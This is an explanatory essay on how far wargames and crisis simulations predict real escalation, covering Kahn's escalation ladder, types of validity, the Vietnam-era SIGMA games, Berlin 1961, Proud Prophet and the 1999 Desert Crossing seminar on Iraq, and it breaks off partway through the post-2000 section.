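# How well wargames and crisis simulations predict real escalation, and what the Cuban missile crisis can test

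## What are wargames and crisis simulations, and in what sense could they predict escalation?

A wargame is a game in which people make decisions for opposing sides in an imagined conflict and face the consequences, without moving real forces. The Prussian army trained officers with Kriegspiel, a board game that simulated combat. Between the two world wars, the United States Navy used games to prepare for war in the Pacific. During the Cold War, American officials took up games again to work out how nuclear weapons had changed war. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, gives this history in PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023). Crisis simulation is a wider term for any model of a confrontation between states, whether people play it, software runs it, or both.

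Governments and researchers use these games to study how a confrontation might turn into war, or into the use of nuclear weapons. Real cases are few and cannot be rerun, but a game can at least have people face the same kinds of decisions. Players may not choose as real leaders would, so one common check is to start a simulation from the opening of a past crisis and compare what happens in it with what happened in reality. The crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet missiles in Cuba, is one example. How much such a check can show depends on what a game produces and on what "prediction" means.

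### One turn of a crisis game

In an invented case, two neighbouring states, Kestria and Dovar, both claim a group of islands. Only Dovar has nuclear weapons, but Kestria has a nuclear-armed ally. Five people play Kestria's government and five play Dovar's, in separate rooms. Four more form the control team, which practitioners often call the "white cell". They run the game, play the ally, the press and everybody else, and decide what happens as a result of each move.

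The game opens with a two-page scenario describing how the crisis developed. Dovar has arrested a Kestrian fishing crew, crowds have marched in both capitals, and Kestria's garrison on the islands has food for nine days. Each team then has forty minutes to write its orders, without seeing the other team's. Kestria's players send two frigates to escort a supply ship and secretly offer talks through the ally. Dovar's players close the waters around the islands and put their missile force on higher alert.

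The control team must now rule on what happens when frigates sail into closed water. Such a ruling is called an adjudication. Organisers can make one with a table of probabilities and a die, with a computer model, or by judgement. Here they judge that a shore battery fires warning shots, and they roll a die to see whether a shell goes astray. One does, and eleven sailors die. They also rule that the secret offer arrives an hour after the shell. A news bulletin reports all this to the two rooms. In the second turn, Kestria's players, who had spent the first looking for a way out, order an attack on the battery.

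After three turns the game stops and everyone meets for the debrief. A Dovar player explains that the team raised the missile alert to satisfy its own generals. Kestria's players had taken the alert as preparation for a strike.

A game produces a chain of decisions and events, along with the players' reasons for their decisions. The order to attack the battery is evidence of how five particular people responded to dead sailors and a missile alert. The sailors' deaths were decided by a die roll, so they are not evidence of how anyone would act, and a different roll would have opened the second turn with a miss and a protest note. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, warns that adjudicators often work under time pressure, out of sight and with aims of their own, and sometimes steer a game toward the outcome they want. Mistakes do similar damage. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War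 Gaming*, gives the example of an umpire who looks up a battle in the wrong weapons table. Every later decision by the players then rests on an error in the game, which can't be excused as the fog of war.

### Escalation and Kahn's ladder

The events around the islands were an escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, especially across a recognised threshold such as first shots or nuclear use. Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, stress in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) that a threshold counts if even one participant considers it significant, so one side can cross it without knowing it exists. They distinguish deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation, and the invented game has all three: Kestria's players chose to attack, Dovar's players alarmed the other side without meaning to, and the shell went astray.

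The best-known picture of the process is the ladder that the American strategist Herman Kahn published in *On Escalation* (1965). At the bottom is an "ostensible crisis", in which, as The Harvard Crimson's *On War and Violence* (1965) explained to readers at the time, neither side takes the other's demands seriously. At the top is "spasm war", in which a nation fires everything it has. Between them lie 44 rungs in seven groups, with a threshold separating each group from the next. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Managing Crises in the Information Age* (2022) sets out the full scheme:

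| Group | Rungs | An example | Threshold above the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis | 1–3 | Solemn and formal declarations | Don't rock the boat |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Show of force | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Large conventional war | No nuclear use |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Local nuclear war | Central sanctuary (attacks on the homeland) |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Attack on an evacuated city | Central war |
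| Military central wars | 32–38 | Attack on the enemy's forces that avoids civilians | City targeting |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Spasm war | None |

Kahn offered the ladder as a convenient list of options, not a forecast. In the extracts that the Hudson Institute has collected, he describes many paths from a low-level crisis to all-out war, "none of which are necessarily or inexorably to be followed". The extracts in the Baloogan Campaign wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* include another image he proposed, a lift in a seven-floor department store, where a leader may get out at any floor and choose among the goods. The lift fits the text better than a ladder does, since leaders may skip rungs or go down again.

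This freedom makes the scheme hard to test. Georgetown Security Studies Review compared it with the first eight months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and judged the match close, except for a few rungs that came late or not at all. But if the rungs can come in any order, hardly any war could contradict the ladder. It is more useful as a scale for recording how far a crisis went. A post on Arms Control Wonk (2009) raised a deeper objection, that Cold War writing on escalation relied heavily on rational choice, and people might not choose rationally once somebody had used a nuclear weapon.

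In 1960 Kahn still wrote as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable. According to Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon*, the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis suggested that a nuclear confrontation could be managed step by step, which led to his ladder. If so, the 1962 crisis is not an independent test of the ladder, because the crisis helped produce it.

### Four kinds of game

The game of Kestria and Dovar could serve different purposes. In a teaching game, the organisers want students to learn something, perhaps how quickly a signal goes wrong, and they may fairly load the die so that a shell hits. Brewer (1974), in *Gaming*, observed that the standard of validation depends on the purpose, so nobody should judge a teaching game as harshly as one that tests a theory. It would be a mistake for someone who later found the teaching game in an archive to treat the stray shell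 as a finding.

An exploratory game puts officials or experts into a worrying situation, usually once, to see what they ask for, argue about and overlook. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, put much of the defence community's gaming in this category. A single play has nothing to be compared with, and they conclude that it shows at best one possible future, not the most likely one. *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming* (2017) points out that a crisis-response game may be designed to study how countries find common ground rather than how a crisis gets worse. If nobody fires in such a game, that is little evidence about the danger of shooting in a real crisis.

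In an experimental wargame, many groups play, and researchers change one feature between two sets of games to measure its effect. RAND had a forerunner by 1990, a superpower crisis game that its designers could record, alter and rerun, described in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990). In a Hoover Institution interview, Schneider described a later series on cyber weaknesses in nuclear command, which ran for three years with 580 players in about 115 teams. In those games, cyber operations contributed to escalation more through misplaced confidence than through fear.

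SIGNAL, a game from Sandia National Laboratories and the University of California, Berkeley, gives up some realism for experimental control. *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap* (Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2020) describes a board with three invented countries: Purple and Green, which have nuclear weapons, and Orange, which does not. In each round the players first trade, talk and place tokens that announce what they might do, and then take turns to carry out those actions or hold back. They score points for territory, population and resources, and can win without fighting. No control team invents events. The researchers classify each round, in effect using a short version of Kahn's ladder. One illustrative sequence runs from peace to a conventional threat, then an exchange of conventional fire, then a single conventional attack, and in the fifth round a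 nuclear exchange. The analysis covered 44 board games from the winter of 2018–19, and the online version had by then added about 500 more.

In the newest kind of game, the players are language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can be told to act as a leader or a government. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) adopts a definition of wargames that requires human players, and Rubel also excludes software running on its own. Games played only by language models are therefore not wargames by these definitions, but they are still crisis simulations. Schneider's group has given one game, about an AI-enabled weapon in a confrontation between the United States and China, to roughly 300 people and to language models. Both groups mostly chose to keep some human control over the weapon. Language models appeal to researchers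 because they can be run through a scenario hundreds of times in an afternoon, but the value of those runs depends on their validity.

### Three kinds of validity

Internal validity is the degree to which a difference between games is due to the feature that was changed. In the 1950s two divisions of RAND played early political-military games, and *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reports that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons while the social scientists held back. This contrast alone does not show that their training caused the difference, because the two groups may also have differed in other ways, including how they understood the exercise. Experimenters address this problem by randomly assigning players to the two versions of a game.

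External validity is the degree to which a result found in a game holds in the real situation the game represents. Tecott argues that when the real stakes are destroyed cities and millions of deaths, it is a leap to assume that players think as policymakers would under that strain. Whether officials or students should play is a separate debate. The scenario also limits how widely a result applies, so a finding about islands and a starving garrison may not hold for a conflict over a land border.

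Face validity means that a game looks plausible to experts. The United States Army has a procedure for checking it, in which experts compare a model and its output with "their estimation of the real world", according to the definition quoted in The Dupuy Institute's *Face Validation* (2019). This catches obvious errors, such as a frigate that crosses an ocean overnight. It cannot show that a game is right about nuclear escalation, because the experts have never seen any, and a sponsor who already knew that their estimate was correct would not need the game. A lack of face validity does not make a game useless, either. The countries in SIGNAL, Purple and Green, are plainly fictional because its designers did not want players to bring their views of real ones.

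Repeating a wargame reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't show that the results would hold in the real world. Peter Perla, a veteran American wargame designer, makes this point in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), by Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues. If game after game about a war in the Baltic states ends the same way, analysts still have to work out why and check that the same reasons apply in the real world, because the games may share a flaw.

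### Four things that "predict" can mean

People who argue about whether games predict often have different claims in mind, and each claim needs its own evidence.

The boldest kind of prediction names the outcome, for example that this crisis will end in a limited war. One correct forecast proves little, since it could be right by chance. Forecasts from games would have to be written down beforehand and be right more often, over a series of crises, than a simple rule such as "nobody will shoot". That rule is hard to beat when the base rate of shooting, meaning how often it happens across all crises of the same kind, is low.

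A more modest kind of prediction gives a probability, which requires running the game many times. Suppose that twenty groups play the islands game and six end in shooting, which suggests a forecast of 30 per cent. With only twenty games, the underlying rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 15 to 52 per cent, and the rate in real crises over the islands could fall outside that range. To test such forecasts, a researcher would collect many of them and check whether shooting followed in roughly three of every ten crises given a 30 per cent forecast. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and event, where 0 is perfect. A 30 per cent forecast scores 0.09 if nobody shoots and 0.49 if somebody does. Forecasts of nuclear use can't be tested this way, because no war between nuclear-armed states has ever led to it.

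A wargame can reveal a possible path to escalation that nobody had considered, and one play can be enough. In 2004 the United States Air Force's head of strategic planning sponsored a game in which escalation ran out of control and surprised both players and controllers. After several such surprises in major games, the Air Force commissioned the *Dangerous Thresholds* study from RAND. The 2004 game did not show how likely its path was. To confirm the value of such a discovery, researchers would need a list of paths, drawn up before the game, that omits the new one. They would then need to check each link in the path against real procedures and forces, and ideally see a later crisis take the same route. They would also need to count the paths that never materialised, because someone who imagines a hundred futures will usually include the right one.

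Experimental wargames are designed to show which way a change pushes decisions. Goldblum and Reddie give the example of comparing how often players strike first with nuclear weapons in games with and without hypersonic missiles. The islands scenario could be tested the same way, with a twelve-hour ultimatum in half the games. If shooting breaks out in twelve of twenty games with the deadline and six of twenty without, the gap is 30 percentage points with a standard error of about 15, which is only suggestive. Other teams can check whether the effect recurs in the game with different players, but confirming that it holds in real crises would require comparing crises with and without deadlines that were otherwise similar. Goldblum and Reddie report some support from SIGNAL for the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely, but there is almost no real-world data against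 which to check the direction of that effect.

### Are games meant to predict at all?

The debate over the merits of crisis games is at least sixty years old. In 1964 Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones argued about them in drafts sent through RAND's internal mail, and Levine published the exchange in 1991 because he thought the issues were still current (A Horse of Peas, *Crisis Games and RAND*, 2007).

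Many practitioners disclaim prediction. Schneider says in the PolicyEd talk that wargames "do not predict what will happen in conflict or crisis" but can explain why and how an outcome came about. In *Professional wargaming*, Curry (2020) counts a game as successful if it had training value, developed new tactics or informed a decision, and does not include accurate forecasting among these criteria. Brewer's survey lists forecasting as one of eight uses under one of six purposes. Yet Schneider also told the Hoover Institution that two American games of 1964 about Vietnam "predicted the future". The remarks are easier to reconcile if Schneider meant in the talk that wargames cannot generally predict outcomes, and in the interview that particular games had shown in advance a path that the war then took.

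The other side advocates repeated games. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe a "complexity-scarcity gap", in which nuclear confrontations are too complicated to model from first principles and too rare for researchers to fit a model to past cases. Kahn made much the same complaint in 1965, that nuclear war lay so far from experience that historical analogies were of little help. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose generating the missing data by having people play games, hundreds at a time. They write that they aim to identify how behaviour changes when a condition changes, and they do not promise to forecast behaviour either.

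Despite the disclaimer, a policy based on a game can imply a forecast. Suppose that after the islands game, Dovar's real defence minister reads the report and orders that a private explanation accompany every future missile alert. The order makes sense only if real Kestrian leaders would read a silent alert much as the five players did. The minister has therefore made a conditional forecast, though without a number.

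Rubel reached this conclusion in 2006 with a more general argument. Knowledge is valid if it corresponds to the world well enough to help solve problems. Someone who has it chooses better than someone who guesses, so it must be predictive to that extent. Rubel still denied that a game could be "truly predictive", because war is full of accidents, and preferred to call its results indicative of possibilities and of likely links between cause and effect. Tecott makes the same point against Lin-Greenberg and colleagues, who advise designers to seek realism rather than prediction. Tecott argues, in effect, that the only reason to want realism is to claim that what moves players would also move leaders. Knowing the causes of a behaviour helps people anticipate it, at least probabilistically.

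Perla's version of the disclaimer is the most careful: "Games do not predict—people do." People still make forecasts on this view, and Perla accepts that others may later judge an insight by whether it anticipated events. The disclaimer still supports a narrower claim, that some uses of games do not require players to resemble leaders. Rubel mentions a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to ask formally for federal help in a disaster and could not just expect it to arrive. That rule applied whoever played the game. Advice about how an adversary will respond to a blockade or a missile alert, however, depends on how well the players resemble the leaders they represent.

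Advocates of repeated games turn to them because real data are missing, but that also means nobody can check the games directly. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest, among other uses, that game data could validate computer models of conflict, but a model that passes this test has been shown to match only a game, not a war. They are right that internal validity does not require players to behave like leaders. If players are simply bolder than presidents, and equally so in every version of the game, a deadline may still push both in the same direction. But if a real deadline has its effect through fear, exhaustion, or a general who will not wait, and the game contains none of these, even the direction of the effect in the game may be wrong. More games of the same design would not reveal the error.

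That leaves indirect checks on confrontations whose course was recorded. An article in the Small Wars Journal suggests either playing a past battle repeatedly and comparing the results with what happened, or playing a coming battle and waiting for the outcome. It cautions that agreement gives the game as a whole some credit but does not confirm that each simplifying assumption in it was correct. The same caution applies to simulated crises.

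## Did Cold War games foresee how real crises unfolded?

American officials ran games of several Cold War confrontations before or during the events, and many of the files are now open. Vietnam offers the fullest comparison. The Joint War Games Agency, a Pentagon office that worked for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, ran a series of games on South-East Asia between 1962 and 1967, code-named SIGMA. Jacob Ganz, who wrote a master's thesis on the series, counted ten games at *To War or Not to War* (2024), a Hoover Institution panel discussion with historians. Hoover's collection documents six of them. Its staff have not found the record of the 1963 game, which the agency had scheduled for 31 October, two days before the murder of South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem.

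### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

The method was close to that of the islands game, and each SIGMA game usually covered two to four months of imagined time.

The 1962 game began in Laos, and the fighting in it spread to Vietnam. It had two teams of about four players, according to the archive's entry for the *SIGMA I-62 Final Report*. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) quotes players on the communist side, the Red team, explaining that "our objective was to win even though it might take years". To them, the American side, Blue, seemed to want only to avoid losing.

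By early 1964 South Vietnam's government was losing ground to the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. Walt Rostow, then head of policy planning at the State Department, proposed threatening to bomb North Vietnam's industry. He argued that a credible threat would make the North's leader, Ho Chi Minh, order the insurgents to cut back, because Ho was "no longer a guerrilla fighter with nothing to lose". In March President Johnson ordered planning for air strikes on the North that could begin on thirty days' notice. Ford, a CIA officer who sat on several of the government's Vietnam working groups, recounts this history in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*.

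SIGMA I-64, played on 6–9 April 1964, examined whether air strikes on North Vietnam could keep South Vietnam from collapsing. The archive's entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* lists three teams of about fifteen players: one for the United States and South Vietnam, one for North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and one for China. Ford describes a working-level game for officers from lieutenant colonel to brigadier general, with intelligence officers spread among the teams. Senior officials came in to criticise it on the last day, though popular accounts tend to present the most powerful men in Washington as the players.

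The April game ended without a decision. Blue's heavy bombing had hurt North Vietnam, but Red was still increasing military pressure on the South. Blue could expand the war and risk bringing in China, or begin to back down and lose prestige. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, angrily claimed that somebody had rigged the game.

The agency ran the problem again in September as SIGMA II-64, this time with senior players and no Chinese team. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, agreed to take part after *SIGMA II-64 Memorandum from W.Y. Smith to Bundy* suggested a mid-month date. In a passage the Hoover panel showed its audience, American aircraft strike the North on 2 April 1965, and Blue watches for signs that Hanoi is halting its offensive but sees none. Viet Cong activity rises at once, and the communist forces in Laos, until then dormant, resume fighting.

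Accounts differ on who played Hanoi. Jacquelyn Schneider, who chaired the panel, believes that John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, was on the Red team in both games of 1964. The Los Angeles Times article *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) reports that General Earle Wheeler led the team, citing Robert Johnson, a State Department official who had directed a study of the bombing plan in 1964. The article places the game in late summer but describes Wheeler as the Army's chief of staff, a post he left in July to become chairman of the Joint Chiefs, so it is unclear which game Johnson meant. The two games went much the same way. Hanoi sent more troops into the South, and play stopped with Blue still bombing and South Vietnam in a worse state than ever.

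### How close was the match?

| | In the SIGMA games | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Hanoi's response to bombing | Persists and sends more troops south | Persisted and sent more troops south |
| Start of sustained bombing | Early spring 1965 | 2 March 1965 |
| Marines land at Da Nang | 26 February 1965 | 8 March 1965 |
| China | A feared opponent if Blue expands the war | Sent support troops, but did not go to war with the United States |
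| Ho Chi Minh | Addresses the United Nations in New York, July 1964 | Made no such visit |

Hanoi's persistence is the best-supported match. The bombing of the North lasted until November 1968, and North Vietnam kept reinforcing the South throughout. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, repeatedly paused the bombing in the hope of opening negotiations, but the historian Mark Moyar said at the Hoover panel that the pauses had no such effect. Talks began in Paris only in May 1968, after President Johnson had cut the bombing back. Mai Elliott, another historian on the panel, said that Ho told his people to fight until the Americans grew tired and left, which is close to the Red players' reasoning in 1962.

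The games correctly predicted that North Vietnam would send troops, but they were less clearly right about why. In the game that Robert Johnson described, Red sent troops in response to American pressure. Moyar, however, dates the departure of North Vietnam's first complete division to the period after the American election of November 1964 and before the bombing campaign began, and Hanoi had probably decided to send its own forces as early as that spring. Some of the escalation would therefore have happened even if the Americans had not bombed.

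The matching dates impress people most, but they are the weakest evidence that the games could predict events. In announcing its panel, the Hoover Institution wrote that the games had accurately predicted when the bombing and the landing at Da Nang would come, though by Ganz's own figures the landing date was off by ten days. More important, the Blue players belonged to a government that was already drawing up plans to bomb at thirty days' notice, under a president who, according to Moyar, wanted no war before the election. Early 1965 was therefore the obvious time for them to pick. They were rehearsing their own plan on roughly their own schedule, so it is hardly surprising that events resembled the game.

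The April scenario also included an invented trip to New York, in which Ho arrived in peasant dress, spoke fluent English and showed the delegates photographs of dead women and children. Nobody counts this against the game as a failed prediction, and rightly, because the organisers were giving Blue a propaganda problem, not making a forecast. But the same reasoning should make us hesitate to credit the game with predicting the Da Nang landing, since a control team can write a landing date into a script as easily as a speech.

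Several other claims look weaker on a close reading. Schneider and Ganz illustrate the futility of bombing with a remark by the game's director in 1964 that North Vietnam "could absorb any quantity of punishment". In the rest of the sentence, the director limits this to what South Vietnam could then deliver by air and commando raids, a small fraction of American air power. Ganz also credits the series with foreseeing more than 500,000 American troops, roughly the number at the war's peak. Teams that play through two to four months of events can hardly reach that figure by their own moves, so either one game jumped ahead by years or a control team projected the total.

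Ganz also says that the games foretold mass protest in the United States. Schneider and Ganz quote a conclusion from the April 1964 report that the plan would need strong backing from the public and Congress. That was a sensible warning, but not a forecast of protest. That same month, two CIA officers who had taken part complained to their director that the game had "seriously underestimated" the effect of public and congressional opinion. They also thought that many players had made "facile assumptions" about what bombing would achieve. The warning about public opinion therefore came as much from the game's critics as from its report.

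Ford, who had no wargame to promote, claims less than the popular accounts do. Ford writes that the real use of air power "somewhat resembled" Blue's course, and that the outcome did too, to some degree. That seems about right. Of the four senses of prediction, the SIGMA games of 1964 met the one about paths, because they laid out a route to a stalemate that Rostow's theory had ruled out, and the war then took a similar one. They also came close to predicting an outcome, on the condition that the United States bombed. They gave no probability, because each scenario ran once, and they didn't measure the effect of bombing, because nobody played the same opening without it.

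Officials had reached the same conclusion before the April game. Robert Johnson's interagency group studied the bombing proposal for about two weeks and reported on 19 March 1964 that Hanoi cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about its factories, and that it would meet American escalation with its own. Intelligence officers who held similar views then sat on the teams in April, so the game and the study are not two independent pieces of evidence.

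The same caution applies to agreement among the games. Schneider and Ganz stress that the result recurred even as the players, rules and scenarios changed. But one agency designed the series, some players returned, and Blue chose the same strategy each time. Schneider adds that a RAND study of Viet Cong morale, based on about 145 interviews, influenced people who played Red and so affected how the control team ruled on bombing. That is unlikely for the April game, because by Elliott's account the researchers presented their findings in Washington only after the naval clashes in the Tonkin Gulf that August.

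LeMay's complaint still needs an answer, because Blue tried gradual pressure while the Air Force wanted heavy bombing from the start. Moyar makes the same criticism and says the teams should also have tried invading the North. Moyar thinks the all-out bombing of 1972, after which Hanoi signed a peace agreement, comes closest to settling whether heavy bombing would have worked. But it is not a clean test, since by then the United States had withdrawn most of its troops and opened relations with China, which Hanoi relied on for supplies. The SIGMA games therefore supported a forecast about gradual bombing but did not test the alternatives.

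At the end of the Hoover panel, Schneider said the control team's hunches in the series about the Viet Cong's will and about opinion at home and abroad were mostly right. But she said this may have been luck, and a hundred more runs might have ended differently.

### Why policy did not change

According to Schneider and Ganz, two of the players, CIA director John McCone and under secretary of state George Ball, recorded that the games had lowered their confidence in bombing. Ball asked Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, why the government was considering air attacks despite "a recently played war game that demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". In October 1964 Ball then wrote a 67-page critique of the whole policy. Later that month William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state and McGeorge's brother, wrote a 42-page paper that, according to the State Department's *Editorial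 Note*, did not try to answer all of Ball's arguments.

Others rejected the result. McGeorge Bundy thought it too pessimistic. McNamara objected that the game put human emotion above rational calculation of damage, an odd objection because the game was testing whether damage would break an enemy's will. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the findings got past McNamara to the president. Robert Johnson thought in 1985 that the president had probably read them, and the documents do not settle the question.

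Schneider suspects that some officials valued the games as a way of keeping the Joint Chiefs busy. William Bundy later described the planning of spring 1964 as an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the president to act before the election. He was describing the whole planning effort, not SIGMA in particular, so his remark supports the suspicion but does not prove it. The 1965 game came too late to inform the president's main decisions. The archive's entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* dates the game to 26 to 30 July. The president had held the decisive meetings on 21 and 22 July, and he announced the troop increase on the 28th, while the teams were still playing. Senior officials cut their briefing on the game to half an hour.

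A more basic explanation, which would hold even if every memorandum had reached the president, is that the games addressed whether bombing would work, while his decision depended on what would happen if the United States gave up. Moyar thinks that Johnson already expected a long and bloody war but believed that leaving would be worse, because the rest of South-East Asia would fall to communism. According to Schneider, the SIGMA series examined that belief a little in 1962, and the later games assumed it. Johnson's study group could not suggest any other strategy that would have prevented a communist victory. An accurate forecast about bombing therefore gave him little reason to change his mind about leaving.

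### Berlin, 1961

Thomas Schelling, an economist whose theory of bargaining through threats influenced McNamara's circle, had already run crisis games for the Kennedy administration in September 1961. East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall a month earlier, and Washington feared a clash over Western access to the city. American officials and advisers played both the Western and the Soviet sides. The scenarios pushed them towards war, but both sides kept finding ways to avoid it.

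A few weeks later, on 27 and 28 October, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the Wall, and then withdrew. This outcome was consistent with the games, but most crises between nuclear powers end without war, so a prediction of peace made without them would also have been right. The games did offer a possible explanation, since each side in them looked for ways out of the crisis and took those it found. Players in other Cold War games were also reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but this reluctance is evidence only about deliberate escalation. If a tank crew at the checkpoint had fired by mistake, the result would have depended on things that calm officials playing a game did not have to face, such as dead soldiers and a local commander with minutes to react.

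The Berlin result was also easier to confirm than to refute. The peaceful outcome in October 1962 was consistent with it, but an accidental war would not have shown that the players were wrong about their own reluctance.

### Levine against Schelling

In a 1964 RAND exchange, Robert Levine attacked crisis games, and Schelling and William Jones defended them. Despite its title, the republished version, *Crisis Games 27 Years Later*, does not assess how the forecasts fared, because all three wrote before anyone could compare the SIGMA games with the bombing.

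Levine thought that gaming introduced biases that made it a poor source even of hypotheses. Levine also worried that readers would treat a game's result as evidence when it wasn't, and would probably mistake it for a policy conclusion if it was written up like one. Schelling defended games because they can surprise analysts. No analyst, however careful, can list the things that would never occur to them, but an opponent in a game can quickly think of one.

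The SIGMA games partly support both Levine and Schelling. In his memorandum to Rusk, Ball did what Levine feared by treating one inconclusive game as if it had strictly "demonstrated" something, although he was right about the bombing. Schelling's argument looks weaker on Vietnam, because Robert Johnson's analysts had thought of Red's response without an opponent, but it explains why a game might unsettle players who hadn't read their paper.

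RAND's *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) drew on three games to which Levine contributed and, among other subjects, compared how violence escalates in games and in real crises. Three games can suggest differences worth examining but are too few to show how often those differences occur.

### Proud Prophet, 1983

In June 1983 the National Defense University in Washington ran Proud Prophet, a large game about global war with the Soviet Union. The State Department, the CIA and many of the military's regional commands took part, and each service chief nominated an officer. The organisers included questions that interested the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger. The government did not release the game's report until December 2012, and then only in part, according to the encyclopedia article *Proud Prophet*.

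The story people retell is more dramatic. In it, Blue used a few nuclear weapons to signal resolve, the Soviet side responded with far more, and the exchange grew into a general war that killed half a billion people at the outset. According to the article, the shaken administration then gave up its more aggressive ideas about nuclear use and turned to stronger conventional forces, rapid reinforcement of Europe and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's proposed missile shield.

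Proud Prophet cannot have caused all the changes credited to it. Reagan announced the missile shield on 23 March 1983, about three months before the game, and the expansion of American conventional forces was already under way. The game may still have turned officials against limited nuclear strikes, but a partly censored report on it cannot confirm this. A historian would need nuclear plans and guidance from before and after June 1983, and evidence that the people who changed them had the game in mind.

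Proud Prophet is harder to judge as a forecast than SIGMA because no war followed to compare it with. Like the 1964 games, it offered a path, in this case from a small nuclear signal to general war, but a single play cannot show how likely that path was. Americans also decided how Moscow would respond in the game. They may have been right that the Soviet Union would not read a nuclear strike as a message, but the game is not independent evidence that they were.

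### The games nobody cites

Famous games are a poor sample of all games. People remember SIGMA because Vietnam went badly and they searched the files for someone who had seen it coming. The Joint War Games Agency noted in 1965 that senior-level games usually took place three or four times a year, not counting working-level games such as SIGMA II-65. At that rate, there would be about 35 senior-level games in ten years. If each had a one-in-ten chance of resembling later events closely enough to look prophetic, three or four would do so by luck on average, and the chance that none did would be under 3 per cent.

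*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* describes early RAND games in which mathematicians launched nuclear weapons and social scientists held back, so the games covered both possible outcomes. The social scientists appear to have had the better insight because no nuclear war followed, but historians would have credited the mathematicians if one had.

People also remember forecasters selectively. Ball is known for foreseeing what would happen in Vietnam, and he deserves that reputation on the bombing. But he also warned, in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*, that sustained bombing would "more than likely" bring war with China, probably within six to nine months, and no such war followed. A fair assessment of the sceptics has to include that forecast alongside the ones that came true.

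Unlike most stories of forgotten prophecy, the SIGMA warning was on record before anyone knew the outcome, because Ball cited the game and the two CIA officers wrote to their director in 1964. Hindsight still affected which warning became famous. To correct for that, researchers would have to list every game in a series and write down what each one implied before looking up what happened. The Hoover collection, which its curators expect to reach about 1,300 documents, makes this possible for some series. Gaps in the collection could still bias the results, because games that led nowhere may also be the ones whose papers nobody kept.

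### Warnings that remove their own test

Successful warnings create the opposite difficulty, because the predicted disaster never happens. Suppose ten games each show a plan ending in disaster. Governments heed six of the warnings and drop those plans, but they carry out the other four, and three of those end badly. Counting the six abandoned plans as false alarms gives the games three correct predictions out of ten, while assuming that all six would have failed gives them nine. Only the four ignored warnings were tested, and three of them were right. Those four may not be typical, since officials may have ignored them for good reasons, such as an unconvincing control team.

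SIGMA's warning could be tested because it had so little effect. If Johnson had refused to bomb in 1965, the April and September games would be two gloomy scenarios about a campaign that never took place, and LeMay's charge that they were rigged would be hard to answer. If Proud Prophet did change American plans, as some accounts say, it has the same problem. The absence of a nuclear war fits both its admirers' claim that the game helped to prevent one and its critics' claim that nobody was about to start one.

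A warning from a game usually rests on a claim about what an opponent would do, and the opponent's plans, orders and minutes can sometimes help test that claim even if the war never happened. If Soviet records showed that commanders had orders to answer any nuclear strike with a massive one, they would support the central step in Proud Prophet. Orders that left room for restraint would count against it. Such records are evidence of what a government intended, but they can't establish what its leaders would have done once the first warhead landed.

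## How have pre-war games compared with the wars fought since 2000?

Much of the Cold War games' reputation comes from hindsight, so a comparison with later wars has to start with dates. A game counts as a forecast only if somebody recorded its result before the event, or if good evidence shows that the game was at least played before it. BASIC's *Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia* (2026) describes two crisis simulations that the think tank ran with Indian and Pakistani participants in Bahrain in February 2026. They may help planners, but they did not forecast the fighting of May 2025, because the players already knew how it had ended. The games below on Iraq, Ukraine and South Asia were played before the fighting they are compared with, though some of their results were written down only afterwards.

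### Iraq: a warning from 1999

General Anthony Zinni, who led Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, in the late 1990s, had a plan for defeating Saddam Hussein's army but none for rebuilding Iraq. He asked other parts of the government to work through what would follow an invasion. According to the Hoover Institution, more than 70 people, including officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA, met on 28–30 June 1999 for a seminar called Desert Crossing. Staff had written a briefing on the findings by 22 July, almost four years before the invasion of March 2003.

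According to the declassified documents introduced in *Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006), participants warned that removing Saddam could open the way to "rival forces bidding for power", split Iraqis along religious or ethnic lines and provoke aggressive neighbours. Some expected a period of widespread bloodshed under any transitional government. Much of this happened after 2003, when Iraq went through an insurgency and then a sectarian civil war.

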